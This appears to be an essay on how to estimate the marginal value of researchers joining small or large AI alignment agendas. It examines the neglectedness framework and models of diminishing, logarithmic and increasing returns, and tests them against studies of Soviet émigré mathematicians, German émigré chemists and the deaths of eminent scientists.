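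A second objection showed that tractability depends on how the problem is defined. Suppose a researcher will solve alignment after 20 years of work. On any given day, the researcher is working both on alignment and on the sub-problem that will be finished by tomorrow. The work and the past effort are the same under both descriptions, so the marginal value is too. But if the sub-problem is worth 1/7,300 of the whole (20 years is about 7,300 days), it must be 7,300 times as tractable. The contributor replied that anyone who knows alignment takes 20 years is no longer using the ignorance prior. This reply is fair, but it limits the 100-fold range to problems of similar breadth whose difficulty is unknown.

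The contributor and a commenter also disagreed about how to interpret past failure, such as when a school pupil has spent 100 hours on a mathematical problem without solving it. The contributor would still give the pupil more than a 1 per cent chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, while the commenter thought less than 1 per cent was reasonable if the pupil had tried every available tool and could learn no new ones. A research agenda can acquire new tools, so its prospects after a decade of slow progress are better than the stuck pupil's, though still worse than those of an agenda that nobody has tried.

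### Estimates that restate an opinion

In 2025 another forum contributor listed ways that ITN estimates go wrong. The most serious was that many of them just turn their author's opinion into numbers and add no independent evidence. For example, in the earlier calculation, one more person was worth 180 microdooms in agent foundations and 12 in interpretability. But a sceptic could include neighbouring theorists in agent foundations, which raises the count from 8 people to 20, and assume that doubling that number solves 1 per cent of the problem instead of 10. The 180 microdooms then fall to about 7, less than the figure for interpretability. Both sets of inputs are defensible, and most people would choose the one that supports what they already believe.

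The contributor thought the framework works best for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. It is harder to apply to alignment agendas, which are approaches to a problem more than problems in themselves, because an approach may be able to solve only part of the problem. The contributor doubted, for example, that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk from rogue AI agents to nearly zero. If perfect interpretability would remove only a fifth of the risk from misaligned AI, then W is the value of removing that fifth. Setting W to the value of removing the whole risk, and assuming that each doubling solves a typical share of it, would overstate the marginal value of a researcher fivefold.

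Assuming that tractability varies by at most a factor of 100 can produce absurd results. Suppose a campaign aims to vaccinate 100 people, and its supporters redefine the goal to include 100,000 more people in a war zone whom they have almost no hope of reaching. Importance rises about 1,000-fold, while neglectedness barely changes because nobody was trying to reach those people. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the campaign looks ten times as good a use of money, although the money would still go to the same 100 people. A researcher makes a similar mistake by describing a small theoretical project as part of "solving agency for superintelligent systems" and then assuming that such a broad problem has ordinary tractability.

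A related mistake is to define a problem broadly when estimating its importance but narrowly when counting the people who work on it. The contributor's example was the effort to improve how institutions make decisions. Success would benefit every important institution, but a count of people who use that label leaves out nearly everyone who makes institutions work better. For agent foundations, the equivalent would be to credit the agenda with the whole value of understanding AI goals while counting only the 8 people at three organisations. The remedy is to decide which work to count, then reduce the importance estimate to cover only that work.

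People also tend to overlook past and future effort. An approach may look neglected because earlier researchers tried it and gave up, or because most of the people who will work on it haven't started yet. Comparing present headcounts can also mislead if the count is more complete for one agenda than for the other. Counts of interpretability researchers may well be incomplete, because large companies employ many of them and disclose little about their staff.

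Multiplying the three factors compounds their errors. If each factor could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of nearly 7. If the errors all point the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 27. They often will, because someone enthusiastic about an agenda tends to be optimistic about every factor. The contributor therefore advised changing several inputs together to reflect a different view of the world, and checking the result against a quite different kind of estimate.

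### Whether neglect means anything when others are informed

Even an honest and careful estimate may put too much weight on neglectedness, because other people have reasons for where they work. One forum contributor set this out in a simple model. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value of joining an agenda is

marginal value = (p + u) / N

Here p is an outsider's estimate of importance times tractability, and u is what that estimate misses, which may be positive or negative. If other people choose agendas for reasons unrelated to u, then u averages zero at every headcount N. The expected marginal value is then p/N, so neglectedness has its full effect.

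If other people can see part of u, they will tend to join agendas where it is high and avoid those where it is low. A small agenda is then likely to have a negative u, and p/N overstates what a newcomer would add. In the extreme case, everyone else shares the outsider's values, knows at least as much and goes wherever they can add most. They keep moving until every agenda with any researchers has the same marginal value. Neglectedness then doesn't help distinguish between active agendas, and agendas with nobody in them have the lowest marginal value.

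Suppose, as an intermediate case, that true importance times tractability rises on average with the square root of an agenda's headcount, because able people can partly tell which agendas deserve their work. The advantage of agent foundations over interpretability then shrinks from a factor of 15 to about 4. Estimating p carefully doesn't remove the problem, because u is by definition the part that the estimate left out.

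Some readers defended neglectedness. One argued that a lack of funding in a small charitable field may mean that nobody has looked, whereas a low price on a financial market suggests that many experts have examined an asset and found little value in it. The same reader thought that work on a neglected topic usually teaches people more because they know so little to begin with. The model's author answered that informed funders would take this into account too, and that information is worth more where many others can act on it. Another reader added that if funders keep backing new ideas after one promising study, they will end up with several that don't work. A study that overturned the evidence for a popular programme could do more good by freeing a large amount of money.

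How much of this applies to alignment depends on how well its researchers and funders know the small agendas, and they probably know them fairly well. The field is small, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's withdrawal was an informed decision that should lower an outsider's estimate. Funders also know about the theoretical work. Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, among the supporters of both sparse coding and the three-person learning-theoretic agenda. If its staff believed that another theorist was worth 33 times as much as another sparse coding researcher, they would presumably keep moving money towards theory until the gap closed. They haven't, which suggests either that they disagree about the gap or that something other than money limits the number of theorists.

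Informed people also choose agendas for reasons that have little to do with impact. The model's author suggested looking for agendas that are neglected for such reasons, and a critic replied that people who use neglectedness well already do this. Interpretability suits ordinary machine learning graduates, produces papers steadily and may help companies improve their products, while agent foundations offers few jobs and no obvious commercial use. The crowding term deserves its full weight to the extent that these differences explain the gap in headcount. But a newcomer should heavily discount the fifteenfold advantage to the extent that people left agent foundations because they had stopped believing in it, unless the newcomer has a specific reason to think they were wrong.

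## Where the assumption of logarithmic returns comes from and where it fails

The fifteenfold advantage also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, under which the value of the next person is inversely proportional to the effort already there. People who justify this assumption often cite a 2014 series of essays by Owen Cotton-Barratt for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group that studied how to choose between causes. The essays derive logarithmic returns in two ways, first for a single problem of unknown difficulty and then for a field of many separate problems. The two derivations rest on different assumptions, and an agenda may satisfy one set but not the other.

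### One problem of unknown difficulty

Suppose a problem takes D researcher-years to solve, and work on it achieves nothing until the total reaches D. If people knew D, the returns curve would be a single step. They can estimate the cost of some hard tasks fairly well, such as giving every child a laptop. For others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, they may not know the difficulty to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30 per cent chance of containing D.

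Uncertainty about D turns the step into a slope. Let a be the lowest plausible difficulty and b the highest, and spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between them. D then has a log-uniform distribution, and the chance that researchers will have solved the problem after R researcher-years is

P(R) = ln(R/a) / ln(b/a)

With a = 10 and b = 100,000 researcher-years, the range covers four orders of magnitude, each with a 25 per cent chance of containing D, the effort needed for success. The first 1,000 researcher-years cover two of the four, so the chance of success by then is 50 per cent. Each doubling of effort within the range adds 7.5 percentage points. This logarithmic returns curve comes entirely from not knowing D.

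The slope of the curve is 1/(R × ln(b/a)), so someone planning the work from the start would expect the researcher-year after the first 1,000 to add about 0.011 percentage points to the chance of success. Someone who joins after 1,000 researcher-years without a solution knows that D must be above 1,000, so all the probability now lies in the two remaining orders of magnitude. The slope becomes 1/(R × ln(b/R)), and the next researcher-year adds about 0.022 points. The next doubling of effort has about a 15 per cent chance of success. If a solution were worth 10,000 microdooms, the newcomer's year would be worth about 2 microdooms.

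The estimate is less sensitive to the guess about b than to an error in R. Raising b a hundredfold, to 10 million, only halves the newcomer's 0.022 points. If past effort was actually 10,000 researcher-years instead of 1,000, the estimate falls to a fifth.

R counts all the work ever done on the problem, whereas most comparisons of agendas use present headcounts. Suppose, with invented histories, that an agenda of 8 people has absorbed 200 researcher-years and an agenda of 120 people has absorbed 600. The smaller agenda's advantage is then about threefold, instead of the fifteenfold advantage that headcounts give. This matters for agent foundations, where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work still counts towards R although its researchers no longer appear in the headcount.

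One objection is that the formula always gives some chance of success in the next hour, even though researchers can often see that no solution is near. Cotton-Barratt agrees that another 100 dollars today would almost certainly not produce a fusion reactor today. But a contribution can still matter years later, because it brings all the later work forward. So even if no solution will come in the next few years, the estimate changes little, provided that other people continue the work.

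The formula also gives odd results after long failure. After 10,000 researcher-years without a solution, the next doubling has a 30 per cent chance of success, and after 50,000 it is certain to succeed, because b is a hard upper limit. A Pareto distribution avoids this because it has no upper limit. The chance of success from one more researcher-year is then α/R, where α is a constant that describes how hard the problem is likely to be. With α at 0.22, the estimate at 1,000 researcher-years is again 0.022 points, but each later doubling has a 14 per cent chance of success, however long the failure has lasted. Both distributions include the factor of 1/R, which matters most for crowding.

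Both distributions assume that a solution exists. In the discussion under the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt advised multiplying the result by the probability that the problem is solvable. This probability should fall as failures accumulate. Suppose it starts at 50 per cent. Half of the cases in which a solution exists would have produced one by 1,000 researcher-years, so if none has been found by then, the probability drops to a third and the chance of success from the next doubling drops from 15 per cent to 5. Someone who suspects that agent foundations has no plan of attack can express that doubt by lowering the probability that the problem is solvable.

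### A field of many problems

For a single problem, the logarithmic curve describes the progress people should expect beforehand, but actual progress is still a step function. Cotton-Barratt's other derivation supports the stronger conclusion that actual progress should also be roughly logarithmic in a field with many different problems.

The argument holds only if the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, the benefit of solving a problem has little to do with its difficulty, and no single benefit dwarfs the rest. Suppose a field has 20 problems that take about one researcher-year each, 20 that take about 10, and 20 that take about 100. The three batches take about 20, 200 and 2,000 researcher-years to solve, and each yields about the same total benefit. Every tenfold increase in effort therefore produces about the same amount of progress.

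In this example, researchers solve the easiest problems first, which makes sense if they know how hard each problem is but not how much it matters. If they knew both, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort. These ratios also spread over several orders of magnitude, so returns are again roughly logarithmic, though perhaps over a different range. If they knew neither, they would work on all the problems in parallel, with equal effort on each. Researchers in real fields presumably fall somewhere between these extremes.

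Returns depart furthest from a logarithm when researchers work on problems in parallel. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, the easiest with a difficulty of 1 and each later one 5 per cent harder than the one before. Researchers have solved 58 problems after 1,000 units of effort and 81 after 2,000. Between those two points the marginal return falls by a factor of only about 1.4, whereas under logarithmic returns it would halve.

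This happens because effort concentrates on fewer and fewer problems. At 1,000 units, 42 problems remain, and each must receive about 0.8 more units before the next one is solved, for a total of 34. At 2,000 units, 19 problems remain, and each must receive about 2.5 more units, for a total of 47. The next solution therefore takes 1.4 times as much effort, although the extra effort per problem has tripled. With 200 problems, most are still unsolved at this stage, and the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the logarithmic prediction.

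Cotton-Barratt suspected that this departure from the logarithm was mostly an artefact. In a real field, work usually raises new questions, so researchers don't run short of things to work on. The classification of finite simple groups might be an exception, because mathematicians set out to list every building block of finite symmetry and eventually had few cases left.

A later forum contributor showed that the result depends on the supply of good projects, meaning how many researcher-years could go to projects that produce at least q units of value per researcher-year. If that number is proportional to 1/q and the best projects are done first, total value grows as the logarithm of researcher-years. If it is proportional to 1/q², good projects run out more slowly and total value grows as the square root. One large funder has modelled global health grants with a still gentler curve, on which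 doubling the spending divides the marginal return by only 1.3. Choosing the logarithm therefore means assuming something about how many good projects an agenda has left.

### What the history of science supports

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already inferred a law of logarithmic returns from observation in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He noted that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially, and concluded that each doubling of resources must produce about the same number of discoveries. He explained this by arguing that progress depends on the limits of scientific instruments. Cotton-Barratt found this work only after deriving logarithmic returns from theory, so the agreement is somewhat more impressive than if he had built the theory to fit the data.

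Cotton-Barratt adds the example of drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate. This fits logarithmic returns, but it isn't clear that a shortage of easy discoveries explains all of it, since stricter rules could have the same effect. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut the cost of a product by a fixed percentage as companies gain experience. This also fits, but deriving it from logarithmic returns requires assuming that effort spent on learning rises in proportion to production and that separate improvements multiply together.

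Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and found that the time they take to resolve fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. If mathematical effort grew by 3 per cent a year, which is only a guess, each doubling of effort would resolve about 13 per cent of the conjectures still open. This resembles the Pareto model, in which the chance of success from the next doubling stays the same even after a long record of failure. The sample is biased because people may remember old conjectures mainly when somebody has solved them, and because unusually hard problems become famous. The data also stop in 2020, when people still did nearly all the work on such conjectures.

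*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) is the most direct test of Rescher's law. It compares the number of first-rate contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the total number of contributors. In the mature periods of both disciplines, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total, while a square root fitted the early phases better. Even in the mature periods, the ratio between the logarithm of the total and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated a good deal, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science progresses in cycles. A field's average pattern over a century may therefore be a poor guide to its next five years.

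The result also depends on what one counts. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors, the returns in mathematics were constant or increasing. Mathematicians could produce many more theorems while the amount of outstanding work grew slowly. Similarly, interpretability researchers might keep producing papers in proportion to their number while insights that lower risk become harder to find. Cotton-Barratt also points out that it is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures a field's progress.

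### The start of a field, its end and a dominant discovery

The theory also predicts that a logarithm should fit young fields badly. If researchers solve the same 100 problems from easiest to hardest, they solve 8 with the first 10 units of effort and 6 with the next 10. The curve begins almost as a straight line because the early problems differ little in difficulty. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return falls by a factor of almost exactly 2, as it would on a logarithmic curve. The last problem takes 125 units, and after about 2,600 units in total no problems remain, so further effort has no value.

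Someone comparing a young agenda with a mature one may therefore need a different curve for each. Suppose returns follow a square root until an agenda has 50 people and a logarithm after that, with the two curves joined so that the slope does not jump. One more person then adds 6 times as much to an agenda of 8 people as to an agenda of 120. With a logarithm throughout, the ratio would be 15, because marginal returns fall faster under a logarithm than under a square root.

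A field can also depend on one discovery that matters far more than the rest. Progress then jumps when the discovery arrives, so adding up many problems no longer gives a smooth curve. Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, or mixing it with the many-problem model. Agent foundations may be such a field. If its value lies mainly in one adequate theory of agency, a steady output of smaller theorems is weak evidence about its returns. In interpretability, an explanation of one behaviour can be useful before anyone has explained the others, so it looks more like a field of many problems, though neither classification is certain.

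### Thresholds

Some problems have a minimum scale below which effort achieves nothing, and a logarithm is then badly wrong about the early stages. The general formula for a problem with one threshold shows when this happens. Let W be the value of a solution and f(R) the probability density of D, which measures how likely the threshold is to lie close to R. Then

marginal value = W × f(R)

An extra researcher-year turns failure into success only if the threshold lies just beyond the point the effort would otherwise have reached. Returns increase where f rises and diminish where it falls. The log-uniform distribution is zero below a, so even Cotton-Barratt's model has an initial stretch where effort brings no chance of success.

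How long returns keep increasing depends on how much people know about the threshold. Suppose the median estimate of D is 1,000 researcher-years and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If there is a two-in-three chance that D lies between 500 and 2,000, returns increase until effort reaches about 620 researcher-years. If the uncertainty is only just wide enough to pass the 30 per cent test, returns start to diminish within the first two months of one researcher's work. Anyone who argues from a threshold therefore needs some specific knowledge of how much work the problem requires.

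People knew enough about the cost of a COVID-19 vaccine that the ignorance prior did not apply. Early work can still be valuable when it attracts later funding, which might make expected returns roughly logarithmic again. But the vaccine was going to receive much more funding whatever the early work achieved. Problems where many small contributions turn out to produce logarithmic returns are much rarer than problems where logarithmic returns are only the best guess beforehand.

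Two of Cotton-Barratt's exceptions involve partial knowledge of this kind. In one, a task combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units. Success is impossible before 1,000 units but may be quite likely soon after. A theory of agency might be like this if developers could apply it to a real system only after a long and fairly routine engineering project. In the other, people already know a slow method that would take 100,000 units and hope to find a quicker one. Expected returns are roughly logarithmic during the search, then jump sharply at the point where the slow method would finish.

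*Against neglectedness*, a forum essay, draws a more radical conclusion from thresholds. It describes "clustered value problems", which yield almost no benefit until the last piece of work is done. Its examples include eliminating an infectious disease and building a safe AI, if any error in the AI's design would be fatal. The essay argues that because these problems require a fixed amount of work and somebody has to do the hard parts, each contribution has the same value and diminishing returns hardly matter.

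This confuses average value with marginal value. An extra year of work brings the solution forward a little if other people would have finished the job anyway, and achieves nothing if they would have stopped far short of the threshold. Cotton-Barratt's first model is also a clustered value problem, but its expected returns still diminish because nobody knows the difficulty, D.

Uncertainty also turns other kinds of threshold into gradual declines in expected value. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) considers a charity that can hand out only so many malaria nets in a year. Donations beyond that limit would be useless that year, but if donors don't know exactly where the limit is, the expected value of their donations declines smoothly. The same applies to an agenda that can absorb only a certain number of newcomers. An outsider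 who thinks the limit is between 5 and 20 should discount the value of the tenth newcomer, but not to zero.

### Whether very small agendas have increasing returns

Even without a threshold in the problem itself, a field may be too small to work efficiently. In *A cause can be too neglected*, forum contributor saulius (2020) describes looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on these issues, which at first seemed to be an advantage. But unlike people who join an established cause, the first people to take up a new one have to build up knowledge from scratch, usually need a new organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and must persuade supporters to care about something unfamiliar.

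In an interview that saulius quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly suggested that returns follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening. In his example, if people suddenly became worried about AI risk and nobody had thought about it before, they would not know what to do and would spend their early effort finding out. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, likewise argues that returns curves differ in both scale and shape, so a headcount does not translate directly into marginal value. Oesterheld expects the first 10,000 dollars in most causes to go towards organising, setting priorities and funding projects that later turn out to be poor choices.

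Returns can also increase as a small organisation grows. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has argued that a charity's fifth employee can easily add more than its fourth, because a larger staff can specialise and spread fixed costs, such as legal registration, over more people. *A formalization of negelectness* extends the argument to whole fields, where universities may start to offer courses only once a subject reaches a certain size.

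In a competitive market, increasing returns tend not to last. A firm whose costs fall as it grows can expand, undercut its competitors and take their customers until the advantage runs out. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that research and charity lack a reliable equivalent of this process. If a small agenda would become much more productive with 20 more people, its researchers can't borrow the money to hire them and repay the lenders out of the benefits. They have to convince funders, who may be unable to distinguish their agenda from one that would waste the money. So a promising agenda could stay too small for years.

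A commenter on saulius's post argued that tractability already covers set-up costs: if one per cent more effort solves very little of the problem, tractability is low. Saulius agreed but found the factors confusing to use for a new cause, where any effort is an infinite percentage increase. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft from October 2025, makes the same argument about thresholds. These replies defend the formula, but the usual way of applying it, which is to take a typical figure for tractability and divide by headcount, still assumes diminishing returns without checking for them.

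One commenter expected set-up costs for baitfish to be modest because animal charities already had the relevant expertise. Saulius thought that experience of campaigning against companies would transfer poorly, but that experience of lobbying and an audience that cares about animals would help. Agent foundations is better placed than a new cause because it can recruit people with ordinary mathematical training and funders already know about it. It is also small partly because a group left, so a newcomer can build on earlier results, though some of the people who could explain them have moved on. Saulius called set-up costs a minor argument and thought the value of finding out whether a new cause is promising could outweigh them.

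In the discussion of *Against neglectedness*, another commenter defended diminishing returns without assuming that researchers choose their projects well. Even if they choose at random, more researchers will take more of the best projects, so a newcomer who can choose better than chance will find fewer good ones left. The essay itself allows for the opposite possibility, that a lot of groundwork may be needed before anyone can tell which projects are good. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the agenda already has a list of problems that a competent newcomer could start on.

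### What this implies for an agenda of 8 and an agenda of 120

It would be easy to conclude that increasing returns favour the larger agenda, but they may not. A simple S-curve is

V(N) = M × N² / (N² + K²)

where M is the most that the agenda could ever achieve and K is the number of people at which it achieves half of that. Each newcomer adds more than the last until N reaches about 0.58 × K, and less from then on. The table assumes that both agendas share the same curve.

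| Shared returns curve | Marginal value at N = 8 ÷ marginal value at N = 120 |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 15 |
| Square root up to 50 people, then logarithmic | 6 |
| S-curve, returns increasing up to 17 people (K = 30) | 17 |
| S-curve, returns increasing up to 40 people (K = 70) | 1 |
| S-curve, returns increasing up to 58 people (K = 100) | 0.4 |

If each new person adds more than the last until an agenda has 17 people, the ninth person in the small agenda adds about 17 times as much as the next person in the agenda of 120, where each new person now adds little. The small agenda loses its advantage only if returns keep increasing up to about 40 people. Set-up work that five or ten people could do is therefore no reason to avoid the small agenda. The case for the larger agenda requires a critical mass several times the size of the smaller one, and nobody has shown that theoretical alignment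 research needs this.

The best choice also depends on how many people join at once, as one of saulius's commenters noticed. On the S-curve with K at 100, a single newcomer adds about 0.2 per cent of M to the agenda of 8 people and 0.4 per cent to the agenda of 120, so a person choosing alone should join the larger one. A funder who could pay for 40 more people would get 18 per cent of M by adding them all to the small agenda and 13 per cent by adding them to the large one. The researcher and the funder can make opposite choices even if they agree about every fact. If the researcher had good reason to think the funder was about to expand the small agenda, joining it would become the researcher's better choice too.

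When both agendas have diminishing returns, a large commitment to one is less necessary. *Concave and convex altruism* shows that a funder does better to split money equally between two causes with identical diminishing returns than to give one cause more. With increasing returns, splitting the money can leave both causes too small to work well.

All these comparisons assume that the two agendas have equally many good projects. *Against neglectedness* argues that returns should diminish more slowly in a larger problem, because it takes more people to work through the easy parts. If interpretability had fifteen times as many projects of every quality as agent foundations, 120 people there would be no more crowded than 8 in agent foundations, whatever the shape of the returns curve. A researcher can check this by asking people in each agenda which worthwhile projects they have had to leave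 undone.

Some economies of scale come from team size, so a newcomer can benefit from them before the whole agenda grows. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns over part of the range of group sizes, which implies that some groups were too small. The 8 people in agent foundations work in three groups. If these groups' output depends on team size in the same way, a ninth researcher could add more by joining one of them than by starting a fourth.

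## What happened when researchers joined or left real fields

The returns curves discussed so far rest on assumptions about how hard problems are and how researchers choose them. Economists have also measured what happens when people join or leave a field. They look for an event that changed the number of researchers for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects, such as the fall of a government or an early death. They then use similar fields that the event didn't affect to estimate what would have happened without it. These studies are most useful for estimating how a newcomer changes what everyone else produces, which can't be determined from a list of publications.

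### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the twentieth century Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact. The Soviet authorities opened letters from abroad, and mathematicians needed permission to publish in other countries, so the two communities developed different specialities. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, including 336 who settled in the United States. These 336 were about 1 per cent of the American total, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. In the ten fields that Soviet mathematicians had favoured most relative to Americans, the émigrés' share of papers by established authors rose to about 12 per cent.

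In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran scored 29,392 American mathematicians on how closely their earlier work matched the Soviet mix of fields. They compared how the output of high and low scorers changed after 1992, controlling for career stage and lasting differences between people. A mathematician whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly lost 0.13 papers a year relative to one whose work was unrelated to it, or 2.2 papers over 17 years.

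Borjas and Doran describe this as a fall of about a third in the average American's output. That is misleading because it compares complete overlap with none, and the average overlap among Americans who supervised doctoral students was only 0.09. At that level, the same estimate implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3 per cent. The quarter of Americans whose research most resembled Soviet work lost more, publishing 14 to 21 per cent less than forecast, depending on the period and the method.

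Young mathematicians suffered most. Those who competed with the émigrés early in their careers were much more likely to stop publishing, and many moved to less productive institutions. The Americans did get new ideas from the émigrés. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. But among the Americans most exposed to the influx, even those who wrote papers with émigrés didn't produce more highly cited work than before, and only avoided the decline their colleagues went through.

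Marginal value depends on total output. Borjas and Doran compared what Americans and émigrés published together with a forecast of what the established Americans would have published without the influx.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for Americans without the influx | 9,482 | 7,547 |
| Americans' actual output | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Émigrés' output in the United States | 371 | 432 |
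| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Difference from forecast | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers mostly made up for a fall in others' output that their arrival had caused. The longer period supports this only weakly, because its 95 per cent range runs from about −40 to 610 papers a year. That range includes both no increase in the total and an increase as large as the émigrés' entire output.

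The forecasts are also unreliable. The influx should hardly have affected the Americans whose work overlapped least with the émigrés', yet they published 1,253 papers a year in the 1990s, 39 per cent more than the forecast of 901. A joint paper counts once for each author, which inflates the total when Americans and émigrés write together. The totals leave out everyone who entered mathematics after 1989. Borjas and Doran studied some of these people separately and found that students with Soviet advisers published more, while students of Americans with Soviet-like research published less. They judged the net effect on students to be slightly negative, but this is hard to interpret because students and advisers choose each other.

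### German chemists and American patents

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the removal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. By 1941 it had dismissed 93 of the 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria. Most of the 93 were Jewish, and 26 went on to work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) studies what American inventors patented afterwards. Its data cover 166 technology classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists held American patents between 1920 and 1970. In 60 of these classes, at least one patent belonged to an émigré.

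Leaving out the émigrés' own patents, Moser and colleagues found that Americans produced about 75 more patents per class per year in the émigré classes than growth in the other 106 classes would have predicted, an increase of 31 per cent. The émigrés may have chosen classes that were about to grow anyway, so the researchers made a second estimate from the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when the chemists had no reason to think about American prospects. This raised the estimated increase to 71 per cent. When each class is allowed to continue on its own earlier trend, the estimates become imprecise and many of the yearly effects are no longer statistically significant.

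Moser and colleagues' estimate describes the arrival of part of a scientific community, so dividing the increase by 26 doesn't give the marginal value of one chemist. An extra 75 patents in each of 60 classes is 4,500 a year, or over 170 per émigré, although only 13 of the 26 ever held an American patent. Some patents are counted in several classes, but that can't explain so large a figure. A better explanation is that the professors were part of a much larger migration. Moser and colleagues traced 34 younger chemists who also moved to the United States and patented in similar areas.

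The growth came from people new to these classes, not from inventors already working in them, who if anything became slightly less likely to patent than inventors elsewhere. About 58 more inventors a year entered each émigré class, an increase of 35 per cent, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Some of the newcomers might otherwise have entered a comparison class. If so, the method overstates the gain, because one person's choice raises output in one group and lowers it in the other. Moser and colleagues found no sign that experienced inventors switched in this way, but nobody can observe where a first-time inventor would have gone instead.

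The effect also built up slowly. The 47 people who shared patents with émigrés had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, but their output in the émigré classes rose most steeply after 1940. For American inventors as a whole, the effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, two decades or more after the dismissals.

### Why mathematicians lost ground and chemistry grew

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, established researchers as a group did not become more productive when distinguished newcomers arrived. The cases differed in whether other people could also enter the field.

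American mathematics had almost no room to expand. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that train PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the leading departments it fell. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused. If a department with a fixed number of posts hires an émigré, someone else doesn't get that post. Inventors, by contrast, don't need a vacant professorship, and the patent office doesn't limit the number of patents it grants.

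Borjas and Doran found some support for this explanation abroad. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, the losses were larger where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians published more in international journals. Competition for posts and competition for journal space both seem to matter, though data from ten countries are limited evidence for separating their effects.

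The studies also count different people. Moser and colleagues include new inventors, who account for most of the growth they found, whereas the totals for mathematicians cover only émigrés and Americans with earlier publications. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the method. But Borjas and Doran later found in *Cognitive Mobility* that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received many émigrés. They concluded that diminishing returns within those fields had outweighed any benefit from the newcomers' ideas. By contrast, the émigré chemists' collaborators concentrated their patents in the émigrés' classes.

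### When a leading scientist dies or leaves

A second way to estimate what a researcher adds is to measure what happens after one is lost. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined the sudden or premature deaths of 112 eminent academic scientists. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. The decline depended more on how close the collaborators' ideas were to the scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that they lost the scientist's knowledge of the subject and not just their company.

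This shows that a leading scientist helps collaborators, but not that the field as a whole is worse off without one. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, therefore looked at everyone in the field. They used text similarity to define 3,076 small subfields around the recent papers of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these with about 31,000 subfields around similar scientists who had not died.

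After a star researcher died, collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators wrote only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by an estimated 5.2 per cent. The 95 per cent range for that estimate runs from about −1 to 11 per cent, so it is uncertain whether total output rose or fell.

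The extra papers came mainly from outsiders with little or no previous work in the subfield, and were cited unusually often. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed. Few of the stars had formal power to keep outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess federal grant applications and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. Consistent with this, the increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, although this correlation may have other causes.

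The totals exclude the star's own papers, so the 5.2 per cent is only the change in what others wrote. The outsiders' old fields may also have lost what the star's subfield gained. The result therefore doesn't show that eminent scientists have a negative marginal value. The safer conclusion is that a prominent researcher can hold back some work while helping with other work, and that an account based only on collaborators will leave out the work held back.

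Fabian Waldinger studied the German universities that lost scientists to the Nazi dismissals. Borjas and Doran report that he found doctoral students did worse after losing an eminent supervisor, but the colleagues who stayed were no less productive. Departments as a whole still declined for a long time. Moser and colleagues attribute the decline to the departments hiring weaker people afterward, which Waldinger also found. Much of a senior scientist's value may therefore lie in training and recruitment, which a newcomer can't provide at first.

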